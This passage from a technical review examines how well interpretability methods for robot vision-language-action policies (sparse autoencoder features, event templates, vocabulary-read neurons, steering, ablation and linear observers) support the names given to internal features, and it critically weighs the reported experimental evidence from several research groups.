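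Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average peaks in episodes with and without the concept, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the peaks. The factor $q$ is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 that TopK keeps.

In an invented example for OPEN, feature A's peak averages 3.0 in episodes with the concept and 1.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Its $d$ is (3.0 − 1.0) / 0.8 = 2.5. If A is active in 10 per cent of samples, its score is 0.25. Feature B's peak averages 2.2 and 1.4, with the same standard deviation, so its $d$ is only 1.0. But B is active in 60 per cent of samples, so its score is 0.60. B therefore ranks above A for OPEN, although A distinguishes the two groups of episodes much better.

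The frequency factor is useful because switching off a feature that rarely reaches the top 64 would seldom change what the robot does. But it also lowers the ranking of features that respond to brief events. Pulling a drawer open takes a small part of an episode, so a feature that fires only during the pull may rank below one that stays on whenever the cabinet is in view. The score also doesn't reflect the difference in their timing, because it keeps only one peak per episode.

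In the latest version of the paper, the lists range from 39 concepts for GR00T N1.5 to 60 for SmolVLA. Three names appear under both spatial relations and objects. Counting them twice raises the total from 79 to 82, which is another possible source of the project page's figure.

The paper also prints much larger numbers, such as 133,000 and 412,000, next to some concepts. These are sums of feature strength over all episodes with the concept, all action tokens and all layers. They grow with the number and length of the episodes, so a larger sum does not mean a feature fits its name better.

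### Perfect separation with ten tasks

High-scoring features reportedly separate the tasks of LIBERO-10 with 100 per cent accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because LIBERO-10 has only ten tasks and a single SAE for π0.5's action expert can contain 8,192 candidate features.

Suppose a feature is unrelated to a concept and its average strengths rank the ten tasks in random order. If the concept occurs in three tasks, the probability that those three rank highest is one in 120. Among 8,192 such features, about 68 would perfectly separate the tasks with the concept from those without it by chance. If the concept occurs in one task, the probability is one in ten, and about 819 features would do so.

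The concept INTERACT occurs in only one LIBERO-10 task. A feature that scores high for it may respond to the interaction, but it may also respond to that task's objects, scene or instruction wording. More episodes of the same ten tasks would not separate these possibilities. A better test would choose features on some tasks and check them on another task that involves the same concept in a different scene. For INTERACT, that task would have to come from outside LIBERO-10.

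A policy's task is also easy to identify from its raw activity. Grant and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activity of individual layers in OpenVLA-OFT. By layer 8, the probes identified the task in 97.7 to 100 per cent of cases. An SAE that reconstructs this activity well will therefore probably contain features that separate the tasks, whatever those features represent.

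Grant and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. When they switched off features they had matched to concepts, they found that some encoded general motor primitives (basic movements that many tasks share) and had no clear meaning of their own.

### Machine-written descriptions

The contrast score produces lists of feature numbers. The X-VLA data card, *Action Atlas*, describes an index that lists the matching features for each concept in each layer. In a further step, a program generated the written descriptions that visitors search on the site.

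In describing their method, Grant and colleagues explain the SAEs, the concept score and the ablations in detail, but they do not say which model wrote the descriptions, what evidence it received or whether anyone checked its accuracy. The evidence matters because a model given video clips might confuse a movement with the object in the picture, while a model given only the names of the tasks where a feature is strongest can do little more than paraphrase the instructions. In the second case, its descriptions would repeat any confusion between concept and task in the score.

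Checking the descriptions would not require any rollouts. A person could read a description and predict which clips in a set the feature fires in. If it fires in half of them, guessing would be right half the time. Clips with and without the feature firing should come from the same tasks, because otherwise a description that only identifies the task would pass.

### Events in the gripper's path

Jin and colleagues at Purdue University define their events before looking at any feature. A program first reduces the gripper's path to a few keyframes, using the fewest needed for straight lines between them to stay within a fixed distance of the real path. For π0.5, this gives about four or five keyframes per rollout in the three shorter LIBERO suites and seven in LIBERO-10.

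Jin and colleagues describe each keyframe by its camera images, the position and state of the gripper, and how much of the rollout has passed. Position alone does not identify the event, because a robot may grasp one object and later release another in nearly the same place. The images get the most weight and the timing the least. They then group similar keyframes within each task and keep the groups that occur in at least half of its rollouts. On π0.5, 172 of 200 groups meet this threshold, or about four events per task.

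The next step is to find features whose strength changes at these events. Jin and colleagues take the 11 timesteps around a keyframe and compare the feature's strength with three templates: a pulse, a step up and a step down. A pulse might fit a feature that responds briefly to a grasp, while a step might fit one that stays on as long as the gripper is closed. If $z_t$ is the feature's strength at timestep $t$ and the keyframe is at $t_i$, the score for a template $\tilde q$ is

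$$s = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde q(\delta)\, z_{t_i+\delta}\Big).$$

Each template has a mean of zero and a norm of one. A feature that is 0 before the keyframe and 1 from then on scores 1.65 on the step-up template. A feature that stays at 10 throughout scores zero, because the template's positive and negative parts cancel. Jin and colleagues average these scores over rollouts and events to rank every feature that ever fires, so nobody has to pick candidates by eye.

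Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, names each event from the task instruction and image sequences of the event from several rollouts. It returns a short phrase and one of six phases, such as "contact" or "detach". Jin and colleagues did this only for OpenVLA's events and did not use the text in the ranking. They say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear, since a phrase describes an event and many features may change at that event. The phrases may also be less reliable than they look, because the model can turn the instruction "put the bowl on the stove" into "placing the bowl on the stove" with little use of the images. The study does not compare the model's answers with a person's.

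The method also misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged. If a cup slips while the arm carries it smoothly towards a shelf, the method may not place a keyframe at the slip. Jin and colleagues suggest adding object motion, contact and force to the signals that define an event.

### Switching event features off

Jin and colleagues tested whether the event ranking selects features that matter by setting the top features to zero, one at a time, and running the policy. They compared the event ranking with ranking by average strength near events, ranking by average strength over the whole task, and picking active features at random. The table gives the share of LIBERO rollouts that succeeded, averaged over the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5.

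| Policy and layer | No edit | Event change | Strength near events | Strength over task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 backbone, 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

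The best evidence for the method comes from OpenVLA, where features that change at events matter more than features that are merely strong, and the two rankings share only 5 per cent of their top features. The result covers only the last layer, which Jin and colleagues chose because OpenVLA almost never succeeded with SAE reconstructions substituted at the earlier layers they tried. It also depends on removing the feature completely. In a separate test on 20 tasks, they reduced the top feature for each task to 60 per cent of its strength, and success stayed at about 72 per cent.

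On π0.5, the same test cannot confirm an event name in either the backbone or the action expert. Removing a single backbone feature hardly affects the robot, whichever ranking the feature came from. Removing 16 random features at once from layer 0 reduced success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8 to 8 per cent, so the backbone does carry information that the robot needs. In the action expert, removing almost any strong feature ruins the rollout. Removing features chosen for strength alone does at least as much damage as removing those chosen for their timing, so the damage does not show that a feature belongs to a particular event.

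Jin and colleagues also tested whether an event feature is specific to its task. For each policy, they sampled 30 events from LIBERO-10, took the highest-scoring feature for each event, and suppressed it in the event's own task and in a different one. On OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the event's own task and by 17.3 in the other. On π0.5, where they only reduced the features to 70 per cent, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features probably take part in movements that many tasks share, such as reaching or grasping, so a name like "placing the mug in the microwave" would be too narrow for most of them, even if they do change at such a moment.

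Another control compares SAE features with directions found by other means. In layer 17 of π0.5's action expert, reducing the selected feature to 60 per cent lowered success from 99 to 77 per cent. An equally large change along a direction from principal component analysis lowered it to 79.5 per cent, and the difference between the two results is within the margin of error. A random direction, chosen in the same way from a set of 64, lowered it to 89 per cent. This experiment is little evidence that SAE features are closer to the causes of the movement than principal components, though they may be easier to name.

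The ranking also depends on the SAE. Jin and colleagues trained several SAEs from different random seeds and matched their features by direction. Between any two SAEs, at most two of the top five features matched. But suppressing top features in the action expert caused damage across SAEs, so the finding that this part of the network is fragile seems more robust than any feature's name.

### Higher bowls and unstable arms

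Success rates don't measure changes in how the robot performs a task, so Jin and colleagues also measured how high it lifts a bowl. At layer 5 of the action expert, multiplying feature 846 by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher in a LIBERO-Spatial task, and all 20 attempts succeeded. Doing the same to feature 948 in a LIBERO-Goal task made it lift the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and all 30 attempts succeeded. But feature 948 came from the random group, so the event ranking had not identified one of the two features that most clearly controlled a movement.

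Later tests with other features gave smaller effects. Multiplying feature 21 by 1.5 raised a bowl by 0.9 centimetres, and doubling it raised the bowl by 0.6. For a milk carton, amplifying the chosen feature worked no better than amplifying a random one. When Jin and colleagues gave the policy an unrelated instruction, it still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts, but amplifying feature 21 did not make it lift the bowl higher. The feature therefore seems to adjust a lift that the policy is already performing, and calling it "lift the bowl" would overstate what it does.

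Strong suppression can make the arm dangerous. With one action-expert feature set to zero, a robot that normally placed a bowl on a plate in 97 steps moved unstably until the 220-step limit. When Jin and colleagues suppressed an OpenVLA feature during a stove task, the arm swung much more widely than usual. Behaviour goes from normal to collapse over a narrow range of feature strengths, so a small error in the setting could matter on a physical robot.

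For that reason, Jin and colleagues limited the range of strengths in their real-robot study, which used one arm of a Mobile ALOHA platform. They fine-tuned π0.5 to approach red or yellow chips on command and swapped the chips' positions between trials so that the robot could not succeed by repeating one movement. Suppressing features in layer 17 of the action expert left the gripper farther from the requested chips, and stronger suppression increased the distance. Results from earlier layers were noisier. The features affected how well the robot followed the instruction, but a label such as "red target" would need evidence that they could reliably make the robot choose a colour, which the study did not find.

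### Reading neurons through the vocabulary

Häon and colleagues get their names from the policy's weights, without recording activity or training an SAE. They use the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, also known as the MLP. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

Each neuron $i$ has a fixed value vector $w_i$, and the input $x$ determines only the vector's weight $f_i(x)$. The vector has the same width as the stream from which the model predicts its output tokens, so Häon and colleagues can multiply it by the model's output matrix and list the tokens it makes most likely. If the list begins "fast, FAST, Fast, quickly", they interpret the neuron as representing speed.

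To check how common such patterns are, they drew ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma and of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. The two models had similar shares of meaningful vectors, although robot training had taught π0-FAST to output only actions. One π0-FAST vector has "tough", "strength" and "toughest" among its top tokens, and another has Spanish given names. A readable neuron may be irrelevant to a robot, since the policy could have kept the one for Spanish names from its earlier training on text without ever using it to move. Four tokens in 30 is also a lenient standard, and they did not count how many random directions would meet it.

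Häon and colleagues then tested the names by steering. In LIBERO, they selected groups of 10 or 20 OpenVLA neurons associated with words for "fast" or "slow" and fixed their weights at values from 2 to 20. The gripper moved 27.7 per cent farther on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, and 148.5 per cent farther in the most extreme setting. They do not report how often the tasks succeeded, so some of the extra movement may come from the arm straying from its task.

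For "up", an algorithm grouped neurons with similar words. Changing such a group across all layers moved the gripper by 0.098 along the Y axis on average. Changing only neurons in the later half of the network moved it by 0.086, and changing only those in the earlier half moved it by 0.007. The small effect in early layers is a reason for caution about the method, because many more layers process those neurons' vectors before the model chooses a token, and the words read from the output matrix may no longer apply. The vertical axis in LIBERO's simulator is normally Z, and Häon and colleagues do not explain what they mean by Y. If their Y axis is horizontal, the experiment shows that "up" neurons move the arm but not that they raise it.

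They also fine-tuned π0-FAST for a physical UR5 robot arm. In one task, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket. The training demonstrations for this task moved at low, medium and high heights, but all had the same instruction. Increasing the weights of six "low" neurons gave the lowest paths over ten rollouts, while doing the same to six random neurons made little difference. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect, but the fine-tuning had never connected that word with height. Steering with the "high" neurons barely changed the path.

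The speed test on the UR5 had a similar outcome, with an effect for "slow" and almost none for "fast". But the robot always followed the unmodified policy, while the researchers calculated the actions that each steered version would have taken from the same observations. This makes the comparison between versions fair, but it doesn't show whether a slowed robot would still finish the task.

The words can fit the chosen neurons loosely. One of the six "low" neurons has "low, high, low, high" at the top of its list, and one of the "high" neurons also promotes "low". These neurons may be about height in general rather than a particular direction. Three of the six "slow" neurons are mainly about "safe", a word the researchers included in their search. Swann and colleagues object that single neurons still mix concepts, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve. Häon and colleagues accept that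 SAEs are better at separating concepts, but chose neurons because robot data are too scarce to train SAEs that cover everything a policy may have learned from text and images.

A later test of the method was less successful. Jin and colleagues picked six vectors each for "red" and "yellow" from their fine-tuned π0.5 and told the robot only to "approach the chips". Over ten rollouts per condition, the colour vectors did not consistently move the arm towards the matching chips, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Steering speed or height may be easier because it changes a movement already under way, whereas steering by colour has to change the movement's target.

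### Neurons with no route to the motion

Grant and colleagues interpreted every feed-forward neuron in π0.5's backbone in a similar way. They linked 40.3 per cent of the 16,384 neurons in the last layer (layer 17) to motion verbs such as "pick" and "push", compared with 25.8 per cent in layer 0. The share linked to gripper states rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent, while the shares linked to objects and spatial relations fell. They interpret this as a progression from representing the scene to representing what the robot should do.

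But the neurons in layer 17 cannot affect the robot's motion. The action expert receives information from the backbone through the keys and values that each layer computes for attention. In layer 17, the feed-forward neurons act after that computation, and Jin and colleagues point out that π0.5 then discards the layer's output. The words may still reflect the backbone's training on text-like action codes, but they do not describe a step in producing the expert's movement.

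The counts also suggest that the categories are too broad. Motion verbs, objects, gripper states, directions and spatial relations together account for 97 per cent of the neurons in layer 17, if no neuron belongs to two groups. Almost every neuron in a model trained largely on general text and images is unlikely to be about manipulation. The last layer of OpenVLA-OFT has 11,008 neurons, of which 7,245 are labelled "in" and 6,727 are labelled "on", so at least 2,964 have both labels. "In" and "on" are also among the most common English words, so a neuron may promote them for reasons unrelated to space.

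### The errors to expect from each kind of name

Each method can give a feature or neuron a plausible name for the wrong reason, and the likely mistake depends on the evidence used to choose the name.

| Source of the name | Assumption | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast between tasks | The tasks differ only in the concept | Calling a cabinet feature "OPEN" |
| Events in the gripper's path | What changes at an event belongs to that event | Calling a general grasping feature "grasp the mug" |
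| Words from the output matrix | Words that a neuron promotes in text also describe its effect on motion | Calling a height neuron "low" |

The methods lead to different mistakes, so combining them can expose some of those mistakes. A user who doubts the OPEN label on a feature in Action Atlas could take the released SAE for X-VLA, record new rollouts and apply Jin and colleagues' templates to the feature's strength. If the feature responds to the opening movement, its strength should change when the drawer starts to move. If it responds to the cabinet, it should already be active before the robot reaches the handle. This comparison needs no steering, but a feature that changes at the right moment could still have several possible names, because the gripper, the drawer and the camera view all change together.

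## Testing a label by changing the feature while the robot acts

An intervention sets a feature to a strength it would not have had on its own, so it can separate things that always change together in the recordings. The robot's response can then support or contradict the feature's label. On the Dr. VLA site, Swann and colleagues describe inspecting the episodes where the feature is strongest as the first half of the evidence for a label, and such interventions as the second.

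### Adding, multiplying and switching off

Additive steering adds a fixed amount of the feature's direction to the activity of every token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lambda v.$$

Here $h_i$ is the activity of token $i$ in one layer, and $v$ is the feature's unit-length column in the SAE's decoder, so $\lambda$ alone determines the size of the push. Swann and colleagues apply the same push to every image patch and word in π0.5's backbone. In the action expert, they apply it to every action token in each of the ten refinement steps.

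Multiplicative steering scales the strength that a feature already has. Grant and colleagues run the SAE alongside the policy to get the strength $z_i$ at each token, and then apply a multiplier $\gamma$. For a single feature, their formula reduces to

$$h_i' = h_i + (\gamma - 1)\,z_i\,v.$$

A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, 1.5 makes the feature half as strong again, and a negative value reverses its direction. Ablation is the case $\gamma = 0$, which subtracts the feature's whole contribution:

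$$h_i' = h_i - z_i\,v.$$

The three-number stream from the TopK example shows how multiplying a feature's score differs from adding its direction. The snapshot was (2.8, 3.4, 1.0), and the dictionary contained A, "gripper closing", B, "object slipping", and C, "bowl in view". B scored only 0.2, so TopK kept A and C and set B to zero. If a user tests B's label by multiplying its score by ten, the result is 10 × 0 = 0, and any other multiplier also gives zero. Adding twice B's direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0), changes the snapshot to (4.4, 2.2, 1.0), where B scores 2.2. The user can then watch whether the robot tightens its grip.

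Ablating A subtracts 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves (0.16, −0.12, 1.0). The small trace of slipping remains because the formula removes only A's contribution. Ablating B changes nothing because B's strength is already zero. This result would not show that the policy ignores slipping, because the trace is still in the stream, in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Additive steering therefore tests what the policy does when a feature is active at an unusual moment, while ablation tests whether the policy needs the feature during a normal task. Jin and colleagues suppressed and amplified features multiplicatively. This may partly explain why amplifying their bowl-lifting feature had no effect under an unrelated instruction, since the feature may hardly have been active.

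### Hovering over the object, or skipping it

Swann and colleagues tested two of their general features, F128 (alignment before a grasp) and F1902 (transport), with additive steering in the LIBERO simulator. They applied the steering from the tenth timestep until the end of the episode.

They steered F128 in three tasks: moving a black bowl from a drawer to a plate, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and putting alphabet soup in a basket. The robot approached the object it was supposed to grasp, then hovered above it without picking it up. They also steered F1902 in the bowl task, the soup task and a task that involved putting a white mug on a plate. The robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal. In the soup task, it ran into the basket and pushed it out of the way.

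Two of the tasks appear in both tests, so the trials cover four of LIBERO's 40 tasks. Swann and colleagues describe the outcomes, show videos and plot the hand's path for F128, but they give no success rates or counts of how often the robot hovered or skipped the grasp. Even if the robot behaved as described in three attempts out of three, the true rate could be as low as 37 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent bound).

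The trials also lack a comparison with other features. Swann and colleagues say that even under strong steering, the policy generally kept approaching relevant objects, trying to grasp them, or pursuing another part of the task. Approaching the object is therefore weak evidence for F128's label, because it also happens when other features are steered. Hovering is more specific, and one could test it by steering 20 random features from the same layer equally strongly and having someone count the hovering episodes without knowing which feature was steered.

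Still, the hovering helps show whether F128 represents the perception that the hand is above an object or the aim of bringing it there, which the recordings could not. If it represented only the perception, we would expect the policy to act as though the hand were already lined up and close the gripper too early. Instead, the hand moved to the object and stopped above it, which fits an aim better. The lack of a grasp also supports the earlier correction of the label to "hand lined up above an object".

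The F1902 trials are less decisive. The robot might go straight to the basket because the feature represents the aim of reaching the goal, or because the policy now represents the soup as already in the gripper. If the second explanation is right, the robot should also try to release the missing can when it arrives. It would also be useful to steer F1902 during the drawer task, where it usually fires although the robot carries nothing. If steering makes the arm pull earlier, "transport" is too narrow a label.

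Swann and colleagues also steered some memorised features. Sometimes the arm drifted in a particular direction, and at other times the robot seemed to repeat a memorised behaviour. Such repetition is better evidence that the policy has memorised behaviour than statistics on how often a feature fires. Confirming the repetition would require comparing the steered path with the demonstration that the feature comes from and with demonstrations of other tasks.

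### Clean features that steer weakly

F128 and F1902 are favourable examples. In discussing limitations, Swann and colleagues report that many features with clean activation patterns have a limited or unpredictable effect when steered. They do not say how many features they tried or how many failed. A user who finds a convincing page in the Dr. VLA browser therefore does not know how likely the feature is to steer the robot in the way its label describes.

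They suggest two reasons. The computation between a feature and the motion is nonlinear, so changing the feature can have effects that are hard to foresee. A feature may also predict an event without helping to cause it. They add that steering still shows some signs of superposition, so steering along one feature's direction can also alter other concepts.

Their way of steering could be another reason. A constant push from the tenth timestep onwards keeps a brief feature such as F1129 active during the approach and the transport as well, which never happens in the recordings. The label "grasp and place" may therefore still be right even if the robot behaves oddly. A fairer test would add the push for a few timesteps while the hand is in mid-air and check whether the gripper closes.

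All the steering trials in the March 2026 paper were in simulation. Grant and colleagues, who cite a later conference version, report that SAE features also steered π0.5's choice of object on a physical DROID robot when the instruction was empty. Without an instruction, the policy has less reason to prefer one object, so this result shows that features can influence an open choice, but not that they can override a command.

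### How far a push travels through the network

The effect of a push also depends on the layer. Swann and colleagues sampled ten random features from each of eight layers in π0.5, four in the backbone and four in the action expert. They pushed each feature with $\lambda = 300$ in five random episodes and measured how far this displaced the robot's hand. The displacement was largest at layer 0 of the action expert and fell sharply in later expert layers. Backbone layers had a weaker effect than expert layers at the same depth, and the last backbone layer, layer 17, had zero effect. This was true of both the LIBERO and DROID versions.

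An effect of exactly zero is surprising, because a large change inside a network normally alters the output at least slightly. Swann and colleagues do not explain it, but the reason is probably that the action expert reads only layer 17's keys and values, which the layer computes before its output. The same reason keeps the layer's feed-forward neurons from affecting the motion. This explanation is an inference from their description of the model and their hooks.

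Layer $\ell$ computes its keys and values from the output $h_{\ell-1}$ of the layer below:

$$K_\ell = N(h_{\ell-1})\,W^K_\ell, \qquad V_\ell = N(h_{\ell-1})\,W^V_\ell.$$

$N$ is a normalisation step, and the two matrices $W$ are fixed after training. The steering hook changes a layer's output, but there is no layer 18 to compute new keys and values from the altered output of layer 17.

If this explanation is right, a feature at the output of layer 17 can be easy to interpret even though changing it cannot move the arm. Its page might show a burst of activity at every grasp and look as convincing as the page for a layer 5 feature. The feature could still be useful in a monitor, because its strength reflects information from lower layers. But a user who wants to know what causes the grasp has to look for a related feature in a lower layer and test that one.

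The same reasoning suggests that other late backbone features have fewer routes to the motion. A push at the output of layer 0 can alter the keys and values of the 17 layers above it, while a push at layer 5 can alter those of 12 layers and a push at layer 11 those of only six. The effect may also depend on which layers are altered, since some may matter much more to the expert than others.

The decline across the action expert's layers is harder to interpret because Swann and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ at every layer. Each layer adds to the stream, so the stream's vector can grow longer with depth, which makes a fixed push smaller relative to it. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured this growth in the backbones of π0 and π0-FAST and suggest that it partly explains why steering has less effect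 in later layers. Setting $\lambda$ to the same fraction of the vector's length at every layer of the action expert could help separate the effect of the push's relative size from the effect of the layer's position.

The pushes followed random features, so the displacements measure how easily each layer can disturb the arm, not how well a user can control it. DROID has no simulator, so its displacements presumably come from predicted actions rather than complete rollouts. A user who wants a predictable change may still do better with a backbone feature such as F128 than with one from the expert's sensitive first layer.

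### Removing one feature at a time

Grant and colleagues used ablation on a much larger scale. They set single features to zero and compared the policy's success rate on a task with that of the unaltered policy. Depending on the policy, ablation had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task.

The table shows these shares next to each policy's normal success rate on LIBERO. The last column covers ablations that stopped the task, defined as those that lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.

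| Policy | Normal success | No effect | Ablations that stopped the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 92% | under 10% at almost every layer |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 82% | under 10% at almost every layer |
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 54% | at least 40% at most layers of the action expert |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 59% | at least 40% at most layers of the action transformer |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 28% | under 10% at almost every layer of the action expert |

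The width of the stream does not explain the differences. X-VLA and π0.5's action expert both use vectors of 1,024 numbers, yet single ablations rarely stop X-VLA and often stop π0.5. Splitting a policy into a backbone and an action expert doesn't explain them either, because SmolVLA's action expert tolerates most ablations.

SmolVLA has the smallest share of ablations without effect, but few of its ablations stop the task, so most must change the success rate by a moderate amount. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If each condition consisted of five independent attempts, two sets of attempts with the unaltered SmolVLA would have the same number of successes only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the unaltered OpenVLA-OFT.

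These percentages are only illustrative. OpenVLA-OFT's actual share of 92 per cent is well above 66, so the attempts were probably not independent, or the criterion for "no effect" allows small differences. But the shares in the table closely track normal success, as expected if less reliable policies produced more accidental differences. Repeated runs without any ablation would show how much of SmolVLA's apparent sensitivity is real.

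### Reasons why an ablation may have no effect

Grant and colleagues interpret the ineffective ablations as a sign that several features represent the same concept, so the policy can lose one of them. Results from X-VLA give this some support. The policy tolerates the loss of most single features, but it fails every task when the researchers set the whole output of any single layer to zero. The comparison is imprecise because zeroing a layer's output also deletes everything that earlier layers have added to the stream, so Grant and colleagues treat such results as upper limits on a layer's importance.

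The label may also be wrong. If a feature labelled OPEN actually responds to the cabinet, the policy may be able to open the drawer without it. In that case, ablating the feature doesn't show how the policy represents opening.

A feature may also be correctly labelled but unused, because a network can carry information that no later computation depends on. The last backbone layer of π0.5 is an extreme example. In such cases, the label describes what the network represents but doesn't explain what the robot does.

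A simpler possibility is that the feature was off. Grant and colleagues point out that a feature with a high average strength may not be among the 64 active ones in a given sample. The frequency factor in their concept score doesn't guarantee that a feature is active when the task depends on it.

Further interventions could help distinguish these explanations. The researcher can first check whether the feature was active during the rollout. If it was, they can remove all the features matched to the same concept at once. If those features are redundant, the robot should then fail in tasks that involve the concept and still succeed in others. If additive steering with a feature changes the robot's behaviour but removing the feature does not, the feature probably has substitutes. If neither has any effect, the policy may not use the feature.

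Success rates also miss changes in how the robot performs a task, so someone testing a feature labelled "transport height" should measure the height.

An ablation supports a feature's label when the robot loses the named ability and keeps the rest. An ablation that stops the task is not necessarily good evidence, because the feature may do something more general than its name suggests. Jin and colleagues found this with their event features. For example, a feature called OPEN is more general than its label if removing it also prevents the robot from putting soup in a basket. At most depths of π0.5's action expert and GR00T's action transformer, a large share of the features tested stop the task when ablated.

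### Steering towards a property named in advance

With an SAE, the researcher finds a feature first and then guesses its name. Buurmeijer and colleagues, a Stanford group that overlaps with the one behind Dr. VLA, work in the opposite order. They choose a measurable property, such as the height of the robot's hand or the object it picks up, and look for a direction in the network that corresponds to it. They can then check the direction against the measured property, whereas someone who names an SAE feature from the episodes that activate it most strongly has no correct answer to compare with.

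Their linear observer predicts the property from $x$, the average of a backbone layer's token vectors:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b.$$

Each observer's weights $w$ and constant $b$ are fit to labelled examples. In tests on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, observers recovered the hand's position with $R^2$ values of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The values were 0.53 to 0.99 for the hand's orientation and lower for the commanded movements. High accuracy for position is unsurprising in π0.5, which receives the robot's joint positions as text. It is more informative in OpenVLA, which receives only one image and the instruction.

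Reading a property accurately does not guarantee control over it. Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that the two are independent, a distinction they take from control theory. They tested control separately with a second component, which makes the smallest push $u$ that brings the prediction into a target range. If the prediction is above the upper limit $y_{\max}$, the push is

$$u = (y_{\max} - \hat{y})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

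If the prediction is below the lower limit, the same formula applies with $y_{\min}$, and if it is already in the range, there is no push. For example, suppose $w = (3, 4)$, the observer predicts a height of 15 centimetres, and the upper limit is 10 centimetres. The push is then (10 − 15)/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). It changes the prediction by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5 centimetres, which brings it exactly to the limit.

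The controller adds $u$ to every token, as Swann and colleagues do with their feature directions. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this is the smallest way to shift the average by $u$. Any other way gives token $i$ a push of $u + r_i$, where the extra parts $r_i$ cancel out over the $N$ tokens. The total squared size is then

$$\sum_i \lVert u + r_i\rVert^2 = N\lVert u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert^2,$$

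which is smallest when every $r_i$ is zero. The proof also gives a reason for applying Dr. VLA's averaged features to all tokens. It concerns only the size of the change, though, and a small change can still disturb the robot if later layers are sensitive to it.

The controller differs from Swann and colleagues' steering mainly by adapting the push to the situation. In a test at layer 9 of π0.5, a constant push moved the average prediction into the target range but left some individual predictions outside. The controller brings every prediction inside by construction. This guarantee applies only to the observer's prediction, so the robot's behaviour still has to be measured in rollouts.

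### Grasps, bowls and bananas

Buurmeijer and colleagues counted how often π0.5 behaved as intended in those rollouts. The wine-bottle test used 100 simulated rollouts per method, and the other three tests each used 50 per method on a physical DROID robot. Neuron steering is the method of Häon and colleagues.

| Intended behaviour | Unmodified | Changed instruction | Neuron steering | Observer and controller |
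|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base, not its top | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle, not its rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller had the best result in every row and added only about 1 per cent to the computing time. In the two rows where it scored 100 per cent, the robot made the intended choice in all 50 rollouts, which is consistent with a true rate of about 93 per cent or more. Buurmeijer and colleagues counted a hardware task as successful if the robot handled the object it had chosen. They did not check whether it could complete the blender or oven task, and do not claim that the method guarantees safety.

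The object tests don't fully establish what the observer learned. The researchers fitted it to the 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy. If the banana was usually on one side of the table, the observer could have learned "reach to the left" instead of "choose the banana", and steering would work equally well as long as the banana stayed on that side. The paper describes no test with the objects swapped. Jin and colleagues' red and yellow chips changed places between trials, so running such an observer on them would be a good way to test whether it learns the object or the location.

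Buurmeijer and colleagues also tried to make π0.5 lift objects in simulation either no higher than 10 centimetres or to at least 20 centimetres. The controller made the robot respect these limits much more often, and the robot still completed most tasks. An alternative method sampled up to 100 possible action chunks at each decision and chose one that respected the limit if there was one. It satisfied either limit in fewer than 10 per cent of rollouts, so the unmodified policy evidently seldom proposes such movements, and steering did more than select among its usual options.

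Directly clipping the commanded movement also worked well, although the lower limit needed a safety margin of 4 centimetres. There may be little reason to intervene inside the network for a simple height limit. Internal steering is more useful for changes that clipping cannot make, such as getting the robot to prefer a mug's handle to its rim.

These tests include a definition of the intended behaviour and a count of how often it occurred, both of which the trials with F128 lack. Both would be easy to add. One could count an attempt as hovering if the hand stays within a few centimetres of a point above the object for 50 timesteps without closing the gripper, and then compare the rates of hovering with and without steering.

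An observer could also help check an SAE label. Feature F586 in DROID seems to encode grip width, which the robot's sensors measure. A user could compare the feature's strength with the measured width and test whether pushing the feature changes how far the gripper closes. But an observer requires someone to think of the property and label examples of it. It would not have revealed that most of π0.5's features are tied to single episodes or scenes, because nobody had specified that property in advance.

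### A gripper direction from a text model's dictionary

The two approaches can be combined by using an SAE's features to build a direction for a behaviour named in advance. Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, did this with Magma, a VLA that contains the language model Llama 3. They took an existing SAE, trained on layer 25 of the text-only Llama model, and attached it to the corresponding layer of Magma.

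They then collected pairs of inputs with similar scenes and instructions, one in which the policy opens the gripper and one in which it closes it. For each pair they subtracted the feature strengths of the second from those of the first, after discarding features that rarely fired or often fired in both. The average difference is the steering direction:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z(x_i^{+}) - z(x_i^{-})\big).$$

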